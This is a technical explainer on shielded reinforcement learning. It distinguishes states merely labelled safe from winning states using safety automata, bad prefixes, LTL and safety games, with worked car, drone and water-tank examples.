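# What counts as a safe state in shielded reinforcement learning

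## Trajectories, shields and the two meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the environment's response, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When the agent controls a vehicle or a robot, some of its errors do damage. A shield is a program that blocks actions that would lead to harm before they reach the environment, both during learning and afterwards.

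Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, such as controllers, which respond continuously to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to learning agents. Their shield, like all later ones, needs a definition of a safe state before it can block any action. "Safe" has two meanings in this literature, and a shield that uses the wrong one will let the agent take actions that lead to harm.

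### Environments, policies and trajectories

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, usually shortened to MDP. It is a tuple $\mathcal{M} = (S, s_I, A, P, R)$ with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $s_I$ is the state in which it starts.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P$ gives the transition probabilities: $P(s,a)(s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
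- $R$ is the reward for each step.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything that affects what can happen next. For a moving car, that includes speed as well as position.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid with wind blowing from the southwest. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally into cell 5B, which is a building.

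A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it maps each state to one action, $\pi\colon S \to A$; more general policies choose at random or take the whole past into account. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ of all future rewards $r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

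A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions so far, $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots s_n$. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calls this a finite history. A continuation is a sequence of further actions and states, $a_n s_{n+1} a_{n+1} s_{n+2} \dots$, that can follow the trajectory, meaning that each step has nonzero probability. A trajectory usually has many continuations, and which one occurs depends on both the agent's actions and the environment.

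### The two positions of a shield

In its simplest form, a shield maps each state to a set of allowed actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and also requires the shielded agent to take the policy's chosen action whenever that action is allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement minimum interference.

A shield can act before or after the agent picks an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as $\sigma_{pre}\colon S \to 2^A$, where $2^A$ is the set of all subsets of $A$. The pre-shield maps the current state to a set of allowed actions, from which the agent picks. A post-shield, $\sigma_{post}\colon S \times A \to A$, takes the current state and the action the agent has picked. It passes an allowed action through and replaces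 a forbidden one. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the allowed action the agent rates highest.

The choice between them is mostly one of engineering. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and for those a pre-shield is easy to install. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that finished learning long ago and has no idea that a shield exists. It does muddle the learning signal, though. If the agent chose to accelerate and the shield braked instead, someone has to decide which action earns the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers: punish the action the agent proposed, or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden action, since proposing it costs nothing. In the first case it probably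 learns, but without any guarantee. Either way the shield has to stay in place after training. (The version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 describes only the shield after the agent; the preprint has both.)

Both positions need the same verdict on each action, so the definition of safety does not depend on where the shield stands.

### Why a penalty does not do the same job

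Subtracting a large number from the agent's reward whenever it causes harm is simpler than restricting its actions, but an agent with no prior knowledge learns about this penalty by causing harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that agents that explore without restriction will inevitably select potentially harmful actions.

Even a perfectly trained agent may risk the penalty, because the penalty is only one term in a sum. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point of reward but ends in a crash once in a thousand times, and a crash carries a penalty of 500 points. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut every time. Discounting weakens the penalty further when the harm comes late. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash twenty steps ahead counts for about 12 per cent of its nominal penalty.

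Lagrangian methods refine this approach by adjusting the weight of the penalty during training until the average amount of harm falls below a limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that these methods often work well in practice, but say they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) similarly object in *RECREG* that such constraints hold only in expectation, so some runs can end badly even when the average is below the limit. They also cite work in which penalties make the optimal policy safe once learning has converged, but with no explicit guarantee before then.

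Alshiekh and colleagues compared the two remedies in a 9-by-9 grid world, where a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or lingering on a bomb. One agent learned without a shield, one without a shield but with large penalties for unsafe actions, and one behind a post-shield. Only the two unshielded agents accumulated negative rewards, so the large penalties did not prevent violations, and the agent trained with them also failed to reach the top score of the other two. Penalties worked better in a later demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone, which the shield's model treats as an enemy, moved through the same space. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but the shielded agent learned much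 faster and never collided in five runs.

Part of the shield's advantage in these comparisons comes from having more information at the start. In the grid world, the researchers computed the shield from an exact model of the environment, while the unshielded agents had to learn the same things by crashing. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable because, if the allowed actions depend on the state, there is no way to know them without such a model. That seems right for anyone who wants no violations during learning, but it also means that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the definition of safety it relies on.

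### Labelled safe and already lost

Alshiekh and colleagues explain that definition with the example of a car driving towards a cliff. A specification that forbids driving off the cliff labels a state safe as long as the car is still on the road. Once the edge is nearer than the car's stopping distance, the car will go over whatever the driver does, but its states are still labelled safe until it crosses the edge.

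A state can therefore be safe in two senses. In the first, which concerns only the present, the specification does not count the state as harm. From here on, "labelled safe" refers only to this sense. In the second, the agent can avoid every state labelled unsafe by acting well from now on, whatever the environment does. Game theorists call states that are safe in the second sense winning states, and the set of all of them the winning region. All other states are losing, including the ones on the last stretch of road.

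The second meaning concerns the possible continuations from a state. A state is winning if the agent can choose its actions so that no response of the environment leads to harm. Some continuations from a winning state may still be harmful. A car parked a kilometre from a cliff is in a winning state, even though its driver could accelerate over the edge. However, the existence of one harmless continuation does not make a state winning, because the agent may be unable to secure it. In the part of the drone example that Könighofer and colleagues draw, cell 4A offers two moves, north and east. East always ends in a building, and north ends in one if the wind is unfavourable, so the drone cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

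A shield that checked only the label of the next state would let the car accelerate as long as the next state was still on the road. At the final step, every available action would lead over the edge, so the shield would have no action to allow. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of a correct shield rules this out because it requires the shield to leave the agent at least one action at every step. Pranger and Könighofer, whose shields tolerate a small risk, allow the least risky actions when none meets the risk limit. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it would come too late to keep the car on the road.

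The two meanings sometimes coincide. In a maze with fixed walls, a robot that moves one cell at a time can always go back the way it came, so checking the next cell is enough. The meanings differ when the system cannot stop or turn back immediately. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. If it heads straight at a wall, it needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets more than 20 pixels closer while turning. A car heading straight at a wall 10 pixels away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The shield reacted to walls less than 60 pixels away, which left room for the turn. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

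### Three sets of safe states in one paper

Alshiekh and colleagues handle the distinction correctly in their mathematics, but their vocabulary hides it. They call two sets of states "safe", but a reader would expect the word to refer to a third.

The specification is a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and leaves its safe states exactly when a violation occurs. $F$ is the set of those safe states, so a state is labeled safe if and only if it is in $F$.

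The set $F^g$ belongs to a game. To plan ahead, the shield's designers combine the safety automaton with an abstraction, a simplified model that allows at least every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment, and treat the result as a game between agent and environment. A state of this game is a pair: a state of the automaton, from the set $Q$, and a state of the abstraction, from the set $Q_\mathcal{M}$. The safe ones are

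$$F^g = (F \times Q_\mathcal{M}) \cup (Q \times (Q_\mathcal{M} \setminus F_\mathcal{M})),$$

where $F_\mathcal{M}$ contains the states of the abstraction in which the environment has so far behaved as the model allows. The first half of the formula is the label again. The second half is stranger. It counts a state as safe whenever the environment has broken the rules of the model, even if the specification has failed too. Suppose the car goes over the cliff because the road was icier than the abstraction permits: in the game, that is a safe state. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into what they call a paradise state. The reason is technical and sound, since a shield can only promise to work in environments that fit its model, but nobody would use the word this way outside the construction.

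The set $W$ is the winning region of the game, a subset of $F^g$. Alshiekh and colleagues call its members winning and do not define them as "safe states", yet $W$ decides which actions the shield treats as safe. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the pre-shield allows exactly the actions

$$\{a \in A \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the game state that follows.

Their water tank example shows how much $F$ and $W$ can differ. The tank holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres per second flow in and possibly nothing flows out. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If the agent opens the valve when the tank is at 95 litres, the level a second later is at most 97 litres, and the automaton is still in $F$. But two more seconds of inflow can bring the level to 101 litres, and closing the valve early would also break the specification.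 The state after opening is therefore outside $W$, and the shield forbids the action, as it does at any level above 93 litres.

Later papers define the terms more clearly, but not uniformly. Könighofer and colleagues divide states into unsafe, dangerous and safe, where "safe" means the winning region and "dangerous" includes the car that can no longer stop. Pranger and Könighofer call a state "dangerous" if no action keeps the risk below the chosen threshold, so whether a state is dangerous depends on the threshold as well as the road.

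Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a state without the label "unsafe" need not be "operationally safe", because the agent may still face a high and unavoidable probability of reaching an unsafe state later. They add the words "under the current policy", so operational safety depends on the policy as well as the state. A car with ample room to brake before the cliff is in a winning state, but it is not operationally safe under a policy that never brakes, since that policy will take it over the edge. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also define the larger sets of states that are acceptable under the best available policy, and these include the state of the car with room to brake.

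## How harm is specified: labels, bad prefixes and safety automata

We need to define harm before we can compute which states are winning. The simplest way is to use a labelling function $\ell\colon S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$, which labels each state of the environment as safe or unsafe. For the delivery drone, cells that contain a building are unsafe and all other cells are safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a more general version. The designer chooses a finite set $AP$ of atomic propositions, which are simple statements such as "the valve is open" that are true or false in each state. The labelling function $L\colon S \to 2^{AP}$ maps each state to the set of statements that are true in it. The trace of a trajectory through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is the sequence $L(s_0)L(s_1)L(s_2)\dots$. A specification classifies each trace as allowed or forbidden, so details missing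 from the labels cannot affect the classification. For their water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the water level to three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Their traces also record the agent's action at each step, because some rules concern the valve.

### Invariants, and a rule that is not one

The simplest specification is "never enter a state labelled unsafe". Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant because it must hold in every state of the run. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) used the example of one process that puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out. If the buffer has room for $b$ messages and holds $n$, the invariant is $0 \le n \le b$. You can check whether it holds from the current state alone.

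Many sensible rules do not have this form. In the 9-by-9 grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If the designer labels the bomb cells unsafe, the robot cannot cross them at all, although the rule allows it to, and if the designer labels them safe, the robot may stay on a bomb forever. No labelling of the cells expresses the rule, because two trajectories can end in the same cell and only one of them may break the rule, depending on how long the robot has been there.

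Alshiekh and colleagues point out that earlier work on safe exploration dealt with invariants, requiring only that the agent never visit an undesirable state. In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan say that most methods that guarantee safety in reinforcement learning still evaluate actions by the current state alone. Shields can also enforce rules about the past, but this requires a definition of violation that applies to traces.

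### Bad prefixes

The definition comes from research on ordinary computer programs. Lamport divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he recalls that he defined safety rigorously in 1984 and that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later.

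The vocabulary that shielding papers use is that of Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001). Let $\Sigma$ be the set of labels that can occur at a single step, $\Sigma^*$ the set of finite traces and $\Sigma^\omega$ the set of infinite ones. A property $\Phi \subseteq \Sigma^\omega$ is the set of infinite traces that the specification allows. A finite trace $x \in \Sigma^*$ is a bad prefix for $\Phi$ if

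$$\text{for all } y \in \Sigma^\omega:\quad xy \notin \Phi,$$

where $xy$ is the trace $x$ followed by $y$. The property is a safety property if every infinite trace outside $\Phi$ begins with a bad prefix.

Kupferman and Vardi illustrate this with the property "always 0 or always 1". Any trace that breaks it contains a 0 next to a 1, and nothing that follows can undo the change. For the bomb rule, $b$ denotes a step on a bomb and $\neg b$ a step off one. Any finite trace with three $b$'s in a row is a bad prefix. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix minimal if no shorter prefix of it is bad. A minimal bad prefix ends at the moment of violation, which for the bomb rule is the third consecutive step on a bomb.

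*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) places only two restrictions on what counts as harm. The harm must be irremediable, so that no good behaviour afterwards makes up for it, and it must happen at an identifiable point.

Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety differs from Lamport's in a way that affects the bomb rule. Lamport assumed that repeating a state any finite number of times never changes whether a trace is allowed, a condition called invariance under stuttering. The bomb rule violates this condition, since repeating a single step on a bomb twice turns an allowed trace into a forbidden one, so it would not count as a safety property under Lamport's 1984 definition. Alpern and Schneider drop the assumption, and shielding needs their version because rules that count steps are ordinary requirements for a controller.

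All these definitions use infinite traces. A learning agent's runs usually end, but the same idea applies to finite traces. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) is about monitors, which are programs that watch a growing finite trace and report its status. A monitor generally has to distinguish a permanent violation from a temporary one that later steps could repair. Violations of safety properties are never temporary, so the monitor can skip the check for temporary violations, which takes a lot of computation.

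### Liveness and the limits of a finite trace

"The robot eventually reaches the charging station" is a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, because the robot could still arrive later. Alpern and Schneider call $\Phi$ a liveness property if for every finite trace $x$ there is some $y \in \Sigma^\omega$ with $xy \in \Phi$. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes.

The requirement that the robot eventually reach the station becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If the robot must arrive within 50 steps, 50 steps without arrival form a bad prefix. Alshiekh and colleagues use a rule of this sort in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the agent steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The rule is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good to happen, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the oxygen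 runs out under water.

Many requirements combine the two. Suppose a drone must deliver its package and never hit a building. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property $\Phi$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their construction shows how to separate them:

1. Let $\overline{\Phi}$ be the smallest safety property that contains $\Phi$. It consists of the infinite traces that never produce a bad prefix for $\Phi$. For the drone, this is "never hit a building".
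2. Let $\Lambda$ contain every trace in $\Phi$ together with every trace outside $\overline{\Phi}$. For the drone, this is "deliver the package or hit a building at some point".
3. The traces in both sets are exactly those in $\Phi$. And $\Lambda$ is a liveness property: a finite trace that is not a bad prefix has a continuation in $\Phi$, and one that is a bad prefix already has all its continuations outside $\overline{\Phi}$.

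The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues describe enforces only the safety part. A drone that never takes off satisfies it perfectly, and it is the reward that gives the agent a reason to fly. (Some later shields protect liveness properties as well.)

The drone's combined rule also shows that a property can have bad prefixes without being a safety property. Hitting a building is a bad prefix, but hovering forever also breaks the rule without ever producing one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or allows every trace, and proves that all safety properties qualify. The drone's rule also qualifies, even though it isn't a safety property. *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* studies properties with at least one bad prefix, which it calls counterable. Even when a rule has bad prefixes, watching for them may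 not catch every violation.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Listing forbidden traces one by one is impractical, so designers usually write specifications as formulas of linear temporal logic, or LTL. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace. An atomic proposition is true at a step if the label of that step contains it. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators that refer to later steps:

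- $X\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ is true one step later.
- $G\varphi$ ("globally"): $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ is true now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.

The rule "never enter an unsafe state" is written $G\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}$. Alshiekh and colleagues give a slightly longer example, $G(r \lor Xg)$, which means that at every step, either $r$ is true or $g$ is true one step later.

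A formula expresses a safety property if negation applies only to atomic propositions and $G$ and $X$ are the only temporal operators. Alechina and Logan explain that this is because $\varphi$ fails at the next step if $X\varphi$ is false, and at some particular step if $G\varphi$ is false. If $F\varphi$ is false, however, $\varphi$ fails at every one of infinitely many steps, so no finite part of the trace can prove that $F\varphi$ is false. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula $Gp \lor (Fq \land G\neg q)$ contains an $F$ but still expresses a safety property, because the part in brackets contradicts itself and only $Gp$ remains.

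The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues has four rules. Two of them are invariants that keep the level above 0 and below 100 litres. The other two protect the valve from wear. One of these is

$$G\big((\mathit{open} \land X\,\mathit{close}) \to (XX\,\mathit{close} \land XXX\,\mathit{close})\big).$$

Each step lasts one second. If the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now, so it stays closed for at least three seconds, counting the second in which it closes. The fourth rule is the same with "open" and "close" swapped.

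The traces *open, close, open* and *open, close, close, open* are minimal bad prefixes for this rule. Both end with an open valve, which is normal in itself. As with the bombs, detecting the violation requires remembering the preceding steps.

The bomb rule has a short formula too:

$$G(\neg b \lor X\neg b \lor XX\neg b).$$

The agent must be off the bombs in at least one of any three consecutive steps. The formula uses only $G$ and $X$, so the rule is a safety property.

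### Building the automaton for the bomb rule

A safety automaton summarises the past in just enough detail for a shield to recognise a violation. The shield needs this summary because it cannot store an ever-growing trace and compare it with an infinite list of bad prefixes. Formally, the automaton is a tuple $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ is the starting state, $\delta\colon Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ is the rule for moving between states, and $F \subseteq Q$ is the set of safe states.

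For the bomb rule, the only relevant fact about the past is how many steps in a row the robot has just spent on a bomb. The count can be zero, one or two, and a count of three is a violation. This gives four states:

| State | Meaning | Next step on a bomb | Next step off the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | not on a bomb | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | on a bomb for one step | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_2$ | on a bomb for two steps in a row | $q_{fail}$ | $q_0$ |
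| $q_{fail}$ | the rule is broken | $q_{fail}$ | $q_{fail}$ |

The safe states are $F = \{q_0, q_1, q_2\}$. Suppose the robot spends two steps on a bomb, one step off and then three steps on. Starting from $q_0$, the automaton moves through $q_1$, $q_2$, $q_0$, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_{fail}$. The step off the bomb resets the count. The automaton never leaves $q_{fail}$, because every continuation of a bad prefix also violates the safety property.

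The meaning of $F$ varies between papers. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same machine but have it accept exactly the bad prefixes, so their set of accepting states, $\mathcal{F}$, would be $\{q_{fail}\}$ here.

The bomb automaton is small, and a limit of $k$ steps instead of two would need only $k+2$ states. But Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton recognising every bad prefix of an LTL safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They also describe a smaller kind, called a fine automaton, which must recognise at least one bad prefix of every forbidden trace, but not necessarily the shortest. It may therefore detect a violation late, for instance by one step.

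Late detection is a defect in a monitor that raises an alarm, but it matters less for a shield that plans ahead. Once a bad prefix has occurred, every continuation is forbidden, so even an automaton that detects it late must eventually reach its failure state, whatever the agent does. The shield therefore treats the states in between as losing. This assumes an automaton with exactly one next state for each label, like the one in the table, and converting a fine automaton to that form can make it larger again.

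### The product of environment and automaton

The grid records where the robot is and the automaton records how long it has been on a bomb. The product construction runs the two side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state $s \in S$ and an automaton state $q \in Q$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves as before and the automaton updates itself from the new label. In the notation of Goodall and Belardinelli,

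$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = P(s,a)(s') \quad\text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),$$

and the probability is zero for any other $q'$. A pair gets the label unsafe exactly when its automaton component is a failure state.

Ignoring the walls, a 9-by-9 grid with four bomb cells has 81 cells, and the automaton has four states, so the product has 324 pairs. Most of them never occur before a violation, because until then the automaton is always in $q_0$ on the 77 ordinary cells and in $q_1$ or $q_2$ on a bomb. The robot can therefore be in $77 + 4 \times 2 = 85$ pairs labelled safe. A third consecutive step on any bomb leads to a pair with $q_{fail}$.

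In this larger space, the bomb rule is again an invariant, because it only requires that the agent never enter a pair labelled unsafe. Lamport asserted in 1977 that any safety property can be expressed as an invariant by adding variables to the program, and he writes in his retrospective that the rigorous definition made this obvious. The automaton's state is one such variable. Kupferman and Vardi use the same reduction to check finished systems, since searching for a reachable unsafe state is much easier than reasoning about infinite traces.

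Whether a bomb cell is safe depends on how long the robot has been there. A robot that has just arrived is in the pair $(s, q_1)$ and may stay for another step, while a robot in $(s, q_2)$ must leave at once, even though the camera image could be identical in both cases. A "safe state" in the shielding literature is often a pair like this, in which $s$ describes the world and $q$ records the history that matters to the specification.

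The agent may need that memory as well. Alshiekh and colleagues assume for their general construction that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a policy based only on the environment's state may miss the required level of safety or earn less reward than it could. The extra input is unnecessary for a plain invariant, because the specification automaton has only one state apart from the error state.

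For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the specification with their abstraction of the tank to get a game with 602 states, after merging all error states into one and all paradise states into another. The valve can have been open or closed for one, two, or at least three seconds, which makes six cases. Six cases times a hundred water levels, plus the two merged states, gives 602. Without the valve rules, the specification would need no memory, and the game would only have to track the water level.

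### Conceivable and permitted continuations

Bad prefixes and losing states both describe unavoidable harm, but over different sets of continuations. A prefix is bad if every continuation $y \in \Sigma^\omega$ results in harm, including label sequences that the environment could never produce. Whether a state is losing depends only on the continuations that the environment permits and on whether the agent can force a harmless one.

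In the car example, the specification is $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$, where *over* means that the car has crossed the edge of the cliff. The car has stayed on the road so far but is now closer to the edge than its braking distance. Its trace is not yet a bad prefix, because it can be extended to a sequence in $\Sigma^\omega$ that satisfies the specification, such as one where the car stops within a single step and stays on the road forever. No real car can stop that fast, but $\Sigma^\omega$ includes physically impossible sequences. The trace becomes a bad prefix only when the car goes over the edge. The state is already losing, though, because every continuation that the road and the brakes permit ends in the fall.

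The bomb rule can produce the same situation. If all four neighbouring cells also contain bombs and the robot has to move one cell at every step, then in $(s, q_2)$ it has not broken a rule yet but will on its next move.

Deciding whether a prefix is bad involves looking ahead, but only to check whether any continuation could logically satisfy the formula. Kupferman and Vardi give the example $G(p \lor (Xq \land X\neg q))$. A single step without $p$ is already a bad prefix, because the only alternative requires $q$ to be both true and false at the next step. They call such a prefix uninformative because the violation is hard to see from the trace alone. A long braking distance does not make a prefix bad, because it does not logically rule out every safe continuation.

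Some losing states still have a harmless permitted continuation, but the agent cannot guarantee that it will occur. For example, the drone in cell 4A can fly north safely only if the wind is favorable. Other losing states have no harmless continuation, as when the car is too close to stop in time.

A designer could try to stop the car in time by changing the labels, so that "unsafe" covers any state where the car is closer to the edge than its braking distance. The specification would then be an invariant that the shield could check one step at a time. But the label would depend on the brakes, the tyres and the weather, and the designer would have to work out the losing states by hand to write it. The original formula $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ is the same for a lorry and a bicycle. If the road ices over, some winning states become losing, but the bad prefixes don't change.

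## Safe states as states from which harm can always be avoided

A numerical version of the car and cliff example shows how far "labelled safe" and "winning" differ. Let $d$ be the car's distance to the edge in cells and $v$ its speed in cells per step. In each step, the driver changes $v$ by $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, but never below zero, and the car then advances by the new $v$. It falls if $d$ reaches 0, so a state $(d,v)$ is labelled safe as long as $d > 0$.

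A car that brakes as hard as possible from speed $v$ covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops. The state $(d,v)$ is therefore winning exactly when $d > v(v-1)/2$. For a parked car, this means $d > 0$. At speed 4, the car needs at least 7 cells. From $(7,4)$ it passes through $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ and stops one cell from the edge.

Now suppose that in any step a gust of wind may push a moving car one extra cell. A car braking from speed 4 moves for three more steps, so gusts can add three cells, and it needs at least 10 cells to stop safely. For speeds of 1 and above, the condition becomes $d > v(v-1)/2 + (v-1)$.

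### Three candidate definitions

If a state counted as safe only when every continuation from it was harmless, a shield would have no safe state to keep the car in, because the agent can always drive over the edge. The condition does describe the result of shielding. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) state in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that once a shield has removed the forbidden actions, every remaining run from a winning state is safe, whatever policy the agent follows.

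Under a more permissive definition, a state is safe if at least one continuation from it is harmless. This is correct in still air, where the driver alone decides what happens. With gusts, the definition wrongly classifies $(7,4)$, $(8,4)$ and $(9,4)$ as safe. If the driver brakes throughout from $(9,4)$ and no gust comes, the car stops with three cells to spare, but if a gust comes in every step, it passes through $(5,3)$ and $(2,2)$ and then falls.

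The third candidate, the winning state, treats the agent's actions and the environment's moves differently. A state is winning if the agent has a strategy that avoids harm whatever the environment may do. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each situation, so it can respond to gusts that have already come, but it must also work if more follow.

| A state is safe if | Agent's actions | Environment's moves | Distance needed at speed 4 under gusts |
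|---|---|---|---|
| every continuation avoids harm | all | all | no distance is enough |
| some continuation avoids harm | some | some | 7 |
| some strategy avoids harm against every environment | some | all | 10 |

The last two rows correspond to two terms from logic, which *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) applies to shields. A specification is satisfiable if some assignment of values to all its variables makes it true. It is realizable if the system can choose its outputs so that the specification holds for every possible input from the environment. Staying on the road from $(9,4)$ is satisfiable but not realizable.

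### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues express the third definition as a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks an observation $l$ from a set $L$, the agent responds with an action $a$ from $A$, and the game moves from state $g$ to $\delta(g,l,a)$. The agent wins a play if all its states lie in the set $F^g$. A strategy is a function $\rho\colon G \times L \to A$, where $G$ is the set of game states. The strategy is winning if the agent wins every play in which it follows $\rho$, and the winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy.

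The strategy needs no memory of its own, because the game state already includes the state of the safety automaton.

For the car, $L$ has two elements, "gust" and "no gust". It doesn't matter whether the driver learns of the gust before or after choosing, because full braking is best either way. The order does matter for the delivery drone, because a drone that could see each gust coming could avoid more buildings than one that has to choose first. The designer can make the agent choose before it knows about the gust by including the position to which the wind has carried the drone in the environment's next observation.

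The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) notes that people who work with safety games often use "safe state" to mean a state in $W$. This is the definition to use for a shield.

### Computing the winning region by deletion

The definition of $W$ mentions all strategies and all infinite plays, but an algorithm can find $W$ by checking single steps. It begins with the states labelled safe and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can push the agent out of the remaining set:

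1. Let $W_0 = F^g$.
2. Let $W_{k+1}$ contain each state $g$ of $W_k$ such that for every $l \in L$ there is an action $a \in A$ with $\delta(g,l,a) \in W_k$.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing. The remaining set is $W$.

In a finite game the algorithm stops, because each round before the last removes at least one state. The result, $W$, is a fixed point, meaning that another round would not change it. It is the greatest fixed point because any set of safe-labelled states in which the agent always has a reply that keeps play inside the set survives every round, and so is contained in $W$.

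The surviving states are winning because, for every observation, the agent has an action that leads back into $W$, and it can keep choosing such actions forever. The deleted states are losing. From a state deleted in round 1, the environment has a move after which every action leads immediately to harm. From a state deleted in round 2, the environment can force the agent into harm or into a state deleted in round 1, and so on. From a state deleted in round $k$, the environment can therefore force harm within $k$ steps. Brorholt and colleagues describe the computation in terms of these losing states. They start with the unsafe states and add every state from which the environment can force the agent into them. The resulting set is called the attractor.

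The method starts with a large set and deletes states from it. Starting with an empty set and adding states once they are known to be safe would never add a first state, because the reasons are circular. For example, a parked car is safe because it can stay parked, so we would already need to know that being parked is safe before we could add that state.

The following table shows the algorithm running on the car with gusts. Each entry is the smallest distance that still belongs to the set.

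| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

In the last column, a car at speed 4 that brakes moves 3 cells, or 4 with a gust, and must still have 1 cell left, so round 1 deletes all distances below 5. Braking leaves the car at speed 3, which now requires at least 4 cells, so round 2 raises the limit for speed 4 to $4 + 4 = 8$. Round 2 also raises the limit for speed 3 to 6, so round 3 raises the limit for speed 4 to $4 + 6 = 10$. A fourth round changes nothing in these columns, but it raises the limit for speed 5 to its final value of 15.

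This gives a pre-shield for the car. If the driver cannot see a gust coming, the shield must allow only actions that lead into $W$ whether or not a gust occurs. At speed 4, it allows only braking at 10 to 14 cells, also allows holding speed from 15 cells, and also allows acceleration from 21. Holding speed 4 at 15 cells moves the car at most 5 cells, so at worst it reaches $(10,4)$, which is still winning.

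Cano Córdoba gives the running time as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. For example, ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

### The limits of the water tank

In the tank example from the earlier sections, the agent must leave the valve open or closed for three seconds after switching it, much as the car cannot stop immediately when it is moving fast. In the model of Alshiekh and colleagues, an open valve lets in at least 1 litre per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and the outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second. The shield therefore needs a lower limit as well as the upper limit of 93 litres for opening the valve. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the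 level has reached 4 litres.

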